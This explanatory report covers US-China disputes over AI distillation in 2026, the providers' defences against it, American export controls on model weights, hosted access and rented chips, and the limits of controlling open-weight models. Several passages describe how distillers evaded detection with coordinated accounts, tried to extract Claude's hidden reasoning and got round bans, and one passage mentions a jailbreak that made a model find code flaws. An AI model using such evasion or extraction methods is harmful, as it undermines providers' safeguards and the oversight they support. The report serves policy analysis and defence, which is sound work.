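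All these figures come from the providers. Anthropic says it identified each developer with high confidence from network addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. The data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of the largest campaign matched MiniMax's published product plans. This evidence is specific, but Anthropic described it without publishing the records, so outsiders cannot check the totals or how Anthropic separated distillation from the unrelated requests it says passed through some of the same accounts.

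In June Anthropic made a larger accusation. It told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

### Washington's accusations and Beijing's replies

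The US government had taken up the companies' complaint by then. In his April memo to federal agency heads, Kratsios said that the distillers used disguised accounts to avoid detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reports that the government would share information with AI companies and help them coordinate their defences. The Chinese embassy called the White House's accusation "pure slander".

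US Commerce Department officials discussed the matter more quietly with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Americans warned that some collection of outputs could amount to intellectual property theft, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. Neither the Commerce Department nor China's internet regulator commented.

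On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), and listed American models that several of these companies had allegedly distilled. They said the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly notes that being aware of the campaigns is a weaker charge than directing them.

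Parts of the advisory need careful reading. The agencies list American models that they say DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, and they date R1's release to early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so DeepSeek could only have used GPT-5's outputs to train later versions, if at all. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an OpenAI open-weight model that anyone could use without logging in.

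China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day and said Washington was seeking a monopoly in AI. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also called distillation a neutral technique that American developers use too, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026, in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper). In these replies, the ministry defended the technique in general and did not dispute particular figures. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

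The charge of a double standard has some basis. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of pirated books to train Claude. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) also repeats a newspaper's claim that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. This affects how much sympathy the American companies deserve, but it is not evidence of whether the campaigns took place.

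Reuters' documents are useful because Chinese researchers and companies wrote many of them for their own purposes. They show that the use of American models' outputs had spread from academic experiments into industry, where companies developed software to automate the process and specialist workers prepared the training material. In February 2026, for instance, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o's plans to train a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents. The government documents encourage distillation as a way to bring cheap AI into factories, but contain no instruction to distil American models. One person told Reuters that Chinese developers had asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

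### The arithmetic of defence

A provider cannot recall outputs, so it has to make collecting them slower, more expensive or less rewarding. If a campaign needs N exchanges and each account yields an average of k before the provider closes it, the campaign needs N/k accounts. Anthropic's February totals of 16 million exchanges and 24,000 accounts give a k of about 670.

Defenders can try to lower k by detecting accounts sooner. They can also raise the price of an account, for instance through identity checks, or make outputs less useful, so that the developer needs more of them to get the same benefit. The table shows how these measures combine. Its starting price of $20 per account is invented, and its sums leave out what the developer pays for the exchanges themselves.

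| Situation | Exchanges needed | Accounts needed | Cost of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: k is 670, an account costs $20 | 16 million | 24,000 | $0.48 million |
| k falls to 67 | 16 million | 240,000 | $4.8 million |
| An account costs $200 | 16 million | 24,000 | $4.8 million |
| Half the outputs are useless | 32 million | 48,000 | $0.96 million |
| All three together | 32 million | 480,000 | $96 million |

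No single measure would deter a company that might otherwise spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a leading model. Together, though, the measures multiply the cost of distillation until it is comparable with the cost of the research it was meant to save. Finding nearly half a million working accounts would also take time, which matters because the teacher's outputs are worth having only while it is ahead.

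The number of exchanges per account varied widely between operations. Anthropic says that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts. Even if it had used a thousand, each would have averaged about 3,400 exchanges, five times the overall average. Closing every account at 670 exchanges would have severely disrupted Moonshot's operation but barely affected one that already made few requests from each account.

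Lowering k does little to hinder small campaigns. Collecting 5,000 answers, the number the Shanghai researchers selected, would take eight accounts at 670 exchanges per account and 75 accounts at 67. Controls on volume are therefore much better at slowing industrial collection than at preventing a skilled team from improving a model in one narrow area.

A rival can also obtain a model's outputs without an account of its own. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign actors have been buying logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. In these cases, the provider sees only ordinary customers. Resellers are one possible source of the logs.

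Judging by Anthropic's own figures, k does not appear to have fallen in the months after February. The campaign Anthropic attributed to Alibaba averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account and about 640,000 exchanges a day for 45 days. The comparison is rough, since different operators may use accounts differently and Anthropic may have become better at linking exchanges to a campaign. Still, the defences announced in February seem unlikely to have quickly made large-scale collection impractical.

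### Defences and the customers they catch

The main way to lower k is a traffic classifier, a program that looks for patterns typical of distillation. A single request to analyse data looks harmless. Anthropic says the pattern becomes clear when variations of the same request arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill. The classifier therefore has to examine groups of accounts as well as single accounts. When it identifies a group, the provider can close every account in it at once, including those that have sent very few requests.

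A cap on use would be a poor substitute, because a busy programmer can send several hundred requests while working on one project. Even a good classifier will wrongly flag many ordinary customers if distillers are rare. Suppose that 25,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts belong to distillers, and that the classifier catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest (both rates are invented). It will flag 22,500 distillers and almost 100,000 ordinary customers. Anthropic's February post lists the company's defences but gives no detection or false-alarm rates for them. Toner expects that many measures against distillation will wrongly flag legitimate activity and hinder normal commercial use.

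Providers can catch more distillation campaigns by sharing indicators, such as network addresses or payment details they have linked to one. Anthropic says it shares them with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. Sharing helps against a developer that spreads its requests over several providers, none of which sees enough to be suspicious. It also makes mistakes more harmful, since a customer whom one company wrongly flags may come under suspicion at others.

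Providers can make a model's outputs less useful for distillation by hiding its reasoning. Many advanced models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps are excellent training material because they show how to reach a solution. Providers often show customers only a summary, which keeps the most instructive part from a student model but also makes it harder for honest users to see where an answer went wrong. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of trying to get Claude to reconstruct its reasoning, and says it has built tools to detect such attempts. A reconstruction may differ from the original steps, but a student model could still learn from it if it leads to the right answer.

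The most contentious defence is to alter the outputs. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that providers subtly change their responses to suspected distillers, which would reduce the benefit of the campaign without revealing that the provider had noticed it. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make outputs less useful for distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers, but it did not explain how they would work. The agencies add that Chinese developers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Altered code that no longer runs is easier to detect than a slightly weaker argument in an essay.

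The same subtlety makes altered outputs risky for customers whom the provider wrongly suspects. The Next Web objects that these customers would get worse answers with no way to tell. A customer who loses an account knows about it and can appeal. The audits of resellers support the objection, because even the researchers' own test could easily miss a partial swap to a weaker model. For someone checking a drug dose or a bridge design, an unnoticed worse answer would do more harm than an account closed by mistake.

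Evidence on how well the defences work is mixed. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, which gave Anthropic a chance to intervene. But when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Just Security says that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, and argues that technical defences will not deter developers who face no serious penalty for trying again. By September, Anthropic had reported attacks by seven China-based laboratories since its first disclosure, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. More reported attacks could mean more distillation or better detection.

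### How much distillation explains

The best way to measure what a student gained would be to train it twice, once with the teacher's outputs and once without. Only the developers have the data and computing power to do that for their leading models. Everyone else has to judge from indirect evidence, and they disagree.

A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an interest in its version, since the official's account supports tougher controls and the other protects the Chinese industry's reputation.

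The September advisory supports the official's view and calls distillation the core of the six companies' AI development. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale, while it shows how badly the developers wanted the data, is weak evidence of how much their models improved. Wildeford and Bearman favour sanctions on the companies involved, but call the size of the effect unclear and disputed. They note that another model's outputs can interact unpredictably with a student model's existing training and do not always improve the model.

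The quantity of text does not show how much a rival can learn from it either. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, well under 1 per cent of the trillions of words on which developers train frontier models. But a low percentage can mislead, as the small Shanghai dataset shows, because developers use carefully chosen examples late in training, when a small number can change how a model applies everything it learned before.

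DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on training V3. The three agencies call this figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. They have a point if that cost includes what American companies spent on developing the teacher models. The price of the exchanges would add much less. Even at a dollar each, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would cost $150,000, although DeepSeek allegedly used other providers' models as well.

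The dates limit how much Kimi K3 can have gained from distillation of the newest American models. The agencies say that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. But Fable 5 was still new in June 2026, and government evaluators were already testing K3 in July. Moonshot probably used the data late in training, where it may have improved particular skills, but the data cannot account for the years of earlier work behind the model. Moonshot could have drawn on older Claude models for longer, and the agencies say it did.

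Toner's judgement fits this evidence best. She considers it well established that Chinese companies distil American models and benefit from it, but unlikely that distillation is the only or even the main reason they are so close behind. She gives at least as much weight to other causes, including real innovation by Chinese scientists and other ways of acquiring American secrets.

A developer that depends on a teacher also has trouble overtaking it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. The Shanghai researchers warned in 2024 that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Bessent's "never" is too strong, because a company can distil in some areas and do its own research in others, and reinforcement learning can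 improve a student model beyond the answers it copied.

Seeing what happens when the supply of outputs shrinks is the closest thing to a test. On 26 November, Reuters reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so, according to two people familiar with the matter. One of them said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

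The timing gives this claim some support. The American rule on rented computing power took effect only on 19 November, so it can hardly explain why a model due that month was still in training. But only one unnamed person attributed the delay to safeguards, and that person did not call them the only cause. A model with roughly three trillion weights could also fall behind for ordinary engineering reasons. The delay was still modest at that point, as Z.AI had hoped to finish by the end of the year before the computing rule threatened to push the release into 2027.

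Z.AI kept improving its products in the meantime. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If independent tests confirm this, the safeguards may have delayed Z.AI's largest model more than they delayed the company's progress.

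## US export controls on model weights, access and rented computing power

Since January 2025 the United States has tried three times to bring frontier AI under its export controls. It first targeted the weights of the strongest closed models, then the use of two hosted models, and in November 2026 the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Export controls cover the movement of things across borders. They suit weights fairly well because weights are files that can be sent abroad, but they suit hosted use and rented computing badly because the machines stay where they are.

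### What counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations define "technology" narrowly, as information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as the process settings for making a chip.

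Sending a controlled item out of the United States is an export, whether it goes by ship or by email. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and a change of user or use within the same foreign country is a "transfer (in-country)". Whether any of these needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the purpose.

Under the regulations, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also exporting it to that person's own country, which is known as a deemed export. An American chip maker may therefore need a licence before a Chinese engineer at its Arizona plant can read certain documents, since he could take the knowledge home. Foreign citizens with permanent residence in the United States do not count as foreign persons.

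Published material falls outside the regulations, apart from some special rules for encryption software. Requiring a licence to share a text or program with one foreign reader would achieve nothing if anyone may obtain it and pass it on. An AI developer could therefore need a licence to send unpublished weights to one trusted laboratory in London, but not to post the same weights online for anyone to download.

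Remote use was outside the rules too. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that a foreign customer's use of software over the internet was not an export if the provider handed over neither technology nor source code. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that a provider of computing capacity is not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". On this view, a foreign engineer who runs a simulation on a server in Ohio receives the results but not the program. The same would seem to hold for someone who queries a hosted AI model.

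### A control on weights that nobody enforced

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the first of the three measures, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, five days before President Biden left office. The rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) and exempted open weights.

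BIS concentrated on weights because a model's design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to work out, whereas the weights come only from a costly training run. It thought storing weights abroad added some risk of theft, even if a reliable company in an allied country held them. But it recognised that American developers might need copies abroad to serve foreign customers well. It therefore decided on licences according to the destination, the model's performance and the security measures the recipient accepted.

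The rule thus restricted where model weights could be sent, but it did not stop a customer in Nairobi from using a model on an American server. Its threshold, set in training operations, was easy to check in a developer's records, but the number of operations is a rough guide to what a model can do. For example, the total for a model trained on another model's outputs leaves out the operations used to train that other model.

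Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and American allies had protested about its effects, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the November 2026 rule removed most of it, including the control list's entry for model weights. So there is no experience to show whether licences would have kept weights safe. American export law now has no control written specifically for model weights, though officials can still tell an individual company that it needs a licence.

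### The letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Officials did that in June 2026. The two Anthropic models affected had the same underlying capabilities, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 had more safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 was available only to selected users. Reddie recounts that an Amazon researcher reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive told the administration about it. When a member of Congress asked about the chief executive's role, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, would neither confirm nor deny it. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reported.

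Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for particular exports without a new published rule. It arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that day and left its other models running.

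Anthropic complied but disagreed. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read code and fix the flaws. The flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and it said other public models could find them too. It also argued that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly every new release if applied across the industry. Because the letter gave no details, outsiders cannot tell how much the shutdown hindered attackers, though the effect was very small if Anthropic was right about the other models.

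Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. The 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The regulations allow BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown found several weaknesses in the letter. Information counts as "technology" when someone needs it to make or use a particular product, but the letter did not identify any product for which Anthropic's models were necessary. The letter also treated API access as a release of technology, which contradicted three opinions still on BIS's website. The provision on military intelligence concerns particular countries, while the licence requirement applied to foreigners from any country. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities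 gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it knew of no precedent for responding with a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world.

The government's position has some precedent in the deemed-export rule, which already treats knowledge as something a company can export. If an American engineer needs a licence to explain a controlled process to a foreign colleague, it seems arbitrary to let anyone with an account get the same explanation from a model. But this argument supports controlling certain answers, not all use. Most requests to a general-purpose model have nothing to do with controlled technology, and a licence requirement for all use applies equally to help with a tenancy agreement and to a working attack on a power company's software.

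### Why Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners

Anthropic said it was not technically feasible to block only foreign persons at short notice. Even checking every user's passport would not have shown who was a foreign person, because a passport does not show whether a foreign citizen has permanent residence in the United States. Users of products that other companies build on the API were harder still to check, because each company sends its users' requests through its own account and Anthropic may know nothing about those users.

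Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, avoided this difficulty. It exempted listed organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. According to Bove, the list included over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anthropic now had to check only whether a customer was on the list, not the nationality of each person working there. Fable remained unavailable, and such a list would have been little help with a model that, by Anthropic's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people.

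On 30 June the government withdrew the restrictions on Fable as well, and Anthropic had restored it worldwide by the next day. S&P Global calls the reversal partial, but Bove reports that both models were again available to the users who had them before. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

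By then one of Anthropic's customers had sued the government. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, filed the suit in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to set the directive aside, arguing in part that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Members of its development team in Canada had lost access at once, and NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". In Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion's chief executive asks what would prevent the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

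A more precise shutdown would not have helped Legion, because its Canadian developers were among the people the order was meant to exclude. The restrictions ended a week later, which solved Legion's problem and may have left the court with nothing to decide. No ruling in the case was publicly known by early December 2026, so it remains unsettled whether a foreign customer's use of a hosted model can be an export.

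The episode showed that Anthropic could withdraw a hosted model worldwide in an evening, far faster than any customs service could recall a shipment of chips. It could not cut off only foreign users that quickly. Selective access took two weeks and relied on a list of approved users, because nobody had a workable way to identify everyone who should be excluded.

Kessler told Congress in July that BIS had not sent the letter to other departments for review and did not have to. State, Defense and Energy officials review export licence applications, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. Kessler also linked the letter to an executive order of 2 June, which invites developers to show the government frontier models up to 30 days before release. Asked how the government could make a reluctant company join this voluntary scheme, he replied that companies now knew BIS had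 "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

That leaves developers much less free to opt out of the voluntary scheme. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that major policy was increasingly being made in private letters to individual companies, when it should be set in public rules for everyone. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could partly fix this by identifying the technical features that worry it and publishing a temporary entry in the control list. Developers would then know before a launch whether they needed a licence, although they would still have to find out who their users were.

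### A limit on rented chips

The November 2026 rule starts from a more familiar export, the AI chip. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on them in other countries. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of such chips. Data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers, and some of the chips probably went on to China.

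The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from listed countries. There are 22 listed countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). Much as in Anthropic's ownership rule, a company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country, so moving the work to a foreign subsidiary does not avoid the licence requirement.

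BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 15,832. The scores of all the chips count towards the threshold. BIS does not say how many chips it takes to reach the threshold, but National Law Review has estimated the number for several Nvidia products.

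| Nvidia chip | Score per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This is a low limit for a frontier developer. At 16 bits, 12 million units amount to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Reaching the Diffusion Rule's 10²⁶ training operations at that rate would take a little over four years, even if every chip ran constantly at its theoretical top speed, which never happens in practice. A company below the limit can adapt an existing model or run a modest service for customers, but it cannot train a new frontier model in one such data centre. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive chips totalling 26.9 million units a year without a licence. That is over twice the new rule's limit, which applies to access rather than shipments.

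The threshold applies to the total computing power a data centre supplies to companies from the listed countries. Two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would take a data centre over the limit, although neither would do so alone. The threshold also applies to linked data centres that share their work. An exception covers systems that only recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social networks, but not systems that generate new content. To use the exception, the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS.

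The rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States, according to National Law Review. Under this rule, a Chinese company may rent a chip in Virginia because the chip has never left the country. This gap results from using export law rather than from an oversight, since export law gives BIS authority over a chip only because it crossed the border.

### Checking the customer's customers

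A chip supplier now has to find out whom its data-centre customer serves. BIS expects it to obtain evidence of how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The supplier cannot protect itself by not asking, because "knowledge" in the regulations includes being aware that something is highly probable. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation until the supplier resolves the doubt.

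The checks must also extend beyond the companies that sign the rental contracts. A licence is required when a permitted customer uses the computing power to train or supply models for companies from the listed countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A data centre operator in Thailand may therefore need to know what a Japanese software firm is training on its chips and for whom, which many firms will regard as a trade secret.

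Even so, data centres can screen their customers more easily than chatbot providers can. Renting the 223 B300 chips that exceed the threshold would cost about $14 million a year at the late November price of $7.19 per chip per hour. Few customers spend that much, and those who do normally negotiate a contract. A data centre can investigate a dozen such customers properly, whereas Anthropic has to judge millions of accounts. Both will struggle most with companies that hide their real owners.

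The licence requirement still applies after the chips arrive. If a data centre later begins to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a transfer (in-country), and whoever possesses the chips needs a licence, even if someone else imported them. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a business that must keep buying American chips.

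The rule also burdens some buyers with no Chinese customers. It requires a licence for any shipment of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. A Brazilian university therefore needs a licence to get the chips for medical research, even though an American cloud company in the same city could receive them without one. The Commerce Department is also considering import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion.

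### The dispute over legal authority

In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. WilmerHale takes the announcement's wording as a sign that officials disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

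BIS's legal authority is clearest for new shipments, because it has long required export licences based on how the recipient will use the goods, and renting out computing power is one such use. Its authority over chips already abroad is less clear. When a data centre in Malaysia takes on a Chinese customer, no chips move, and the company selling the service may have no American owner. BIS had previously advised that the regulations did not cover such a service, and WilmerHale doubts that the present statute supports every part of the change. The firm adds that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences are supposed to lift.

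Congress could settle this by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled items. The bill has had some bipartisan support but will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. BIS had argued for the bill, so anyone who challenges the rule can ask why it wanted a new power if it already had one. BIS could answer that it wanted Congress to remove doubt about an existing power, but that is harder to reconcile with the advice it had been giving companies. The bill also matters for the June letter, which also rests on an assumed power over remote access.

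BIS also maintains that some of these rentals were already illegal. An October 2023 rule restricted exports of advanced chips "for" a company headquartered in China. BIS now reads "for" to cover a Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it urges companies that broke the rule to report themselves. National Law Review objects that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements significant but contestable.

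A court may eventually reject parts of the rule, but many data centres will probably obey it in the meantime. An operator that wins its case in two years could still lose its supply of new chips before then.

### What Chinese developers could lose

Moonshot has the most to lose among the companies whose expectations are public. It usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times on 26 November, that Moonshot expects the interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. That complete loss had not happened. Existing services could continue for 90 days, BIS decides on licences case by case, and the threshold still allows smaller rentals.

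If the forecast is right and Moonshot releases a model every year instead of every six months, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Moonshot would then be about three months further behind the frontier on average, assuming each model is as close to it on release day as before. That is a lot for a company in a group that trailed by an estimated three to six months. The loss could be larger, because a developer with less computing power may release weaker models as well as fewer of them.

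Early market reports are consistent with a fall in Chinese demand. The Business Times reported that data centres in Asia were approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the rental price of a B300 chip had dropped 7 per cent between the end of October and 24 November. Rents can also fall for other reasons, such as new supply, so a few weeks of prices are weak evidence.

Chinese developers may also find other sources of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, made it easier to get licences for some direct chip sales to China by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Companies that can buy these chips have less need to rent them in Malaysia.

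Enforcement will require staff to examine the customer records of data centres on several continents. In July, four months before it took on this task, BIS was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

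## Open-weight models: what can be controlled after release

American export rules exempt published weights, so a developer in the United States can put a model online without asking permission. Chinese developers have mostly been free to do the same. After publication, other people decide where the files go. Many of them could limit the model's spread, but each could affect only some of the copies.

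### From upload to use

A release usually begins on a repository, a website that stores models for others to download. The best known is Hugging Face, an American company that Nvidia has agreed to buy. Nvidia says Hugging Face has 18 million users, who share more than 3 million models. Its main Chinese counterpart is ModelScope, which Alibaba runs. Developers often upload the same files to both, and other people set up further copies, called mirrors.

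Many users never use the original files. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, and volunteers round the weights to 4 bits, which shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size but loses some quality. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17 per cent before 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. Many of these developers compress, adapt and pass on models that larger organisations trained.

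Others retrain a model and give it a new name. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model, with money from a government programme. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Rakuten's model would keep working even if DeepSeek deleted V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is similarly built on Alibaba's Qwen.

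Finally, someone has to run the model. A small model can run on a laptop, but most people who want to use a large one go to a hosting company, which runs open-weight models on its own servers and sells access to them. For example, Airbnb's customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that Airbnb says it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate. Those providers could switch the service off even though Alibaba could not.

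| Stage | Who can intervene | What the intervention reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | The developer and its government | Every later copy |
| Official page on a repository | The developer, the repository and the government it answers to | New downloads from that page |
| Mirrors and other repositories | Each operator separately | The copies on that site |
| Compressed and retrained versions | Whoever publishes or hosts them | That version, if someone recognises where it came from |
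| Hosting company | The company and the governments where it operates | Every customer who uses the model through it |
| Private machine | Its owner and, indirectly, whoever controls the supply of chips | Very little, unless the model needs a data centre |

### What it takes to copy a model and to run it

A model with 1.05 trillion weights compressed to 4 bits each takes up 4.2 trillion bits, or 525 gigabytes. The file fits on one portable drive, and a connection that carries one gigabit per second transfers it in 70 minutes.

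To run the model at a useful speed, its owner has to load the weights into the memory of AI chips. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, such as Nvidia's H100, holds less than a sixth of this model, so storing it takes at least seven chips. Seven would leave only 35 gigabytes for the text the model is working on, so the owner would probably use a standard server with eight.

A determined group needs only one server. Suppose a server produces 2,000 tokens per second and each user needs 20,000 tokens a day (both numbers are invented). It could serve about 8,600 people if it ran around the clock. Serving a million such users would take 116 servers with eight chips each. That is 928 chips, more than the 758 H100s at which the American rule on rented computing begins to apply. The service would also need electricity, engineers and a building that officials can find.

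Copying even a very large model costs little, but running it for a large public is expensive. Controls on hardware can therefore hinder a national chatbot service, but they can't stop a ministry or a criminal group with a single server from running one. They are even less effective for small models, since a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight and runs on an ordinary laptop.

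### Approval before download: the LLaMA leak

Some developers have tried to keep control by choosing who may download the weights. Meta did this in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Researchers applied for access, and Meta considered each application. The researchers it approved agreed to use the models only for non-commercial research.

About a week after the announcement, someone posted the model's weights on a public forum through a file-sharing network. Meta said that some people had tried to bypass its approval process, but defended the process as balancing openness and responsibility. Later that month, Meta had GitHub remove a program that downloaded the weights. By then many people had copies, and programmers were running the smaller versions on their laptops.

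Requiring approval did not keep LLaMA's weights secret, because any recipient could leak a complete, working copy. It still limited companies, since a start-up could not openly sell a product built on LLaMA without admitting that it had broken Meta's terms. This changed in July 2023, when Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for commercial use as well.

Developers can still require people to request access on Hugging Face, where users give their contact details and the developer approves requests automatically or one at a time. This creates a record of who asked for the model, but the developer usually learns that someone passed it on only if the files turn up elsewhere.

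### Licences that exclude territories

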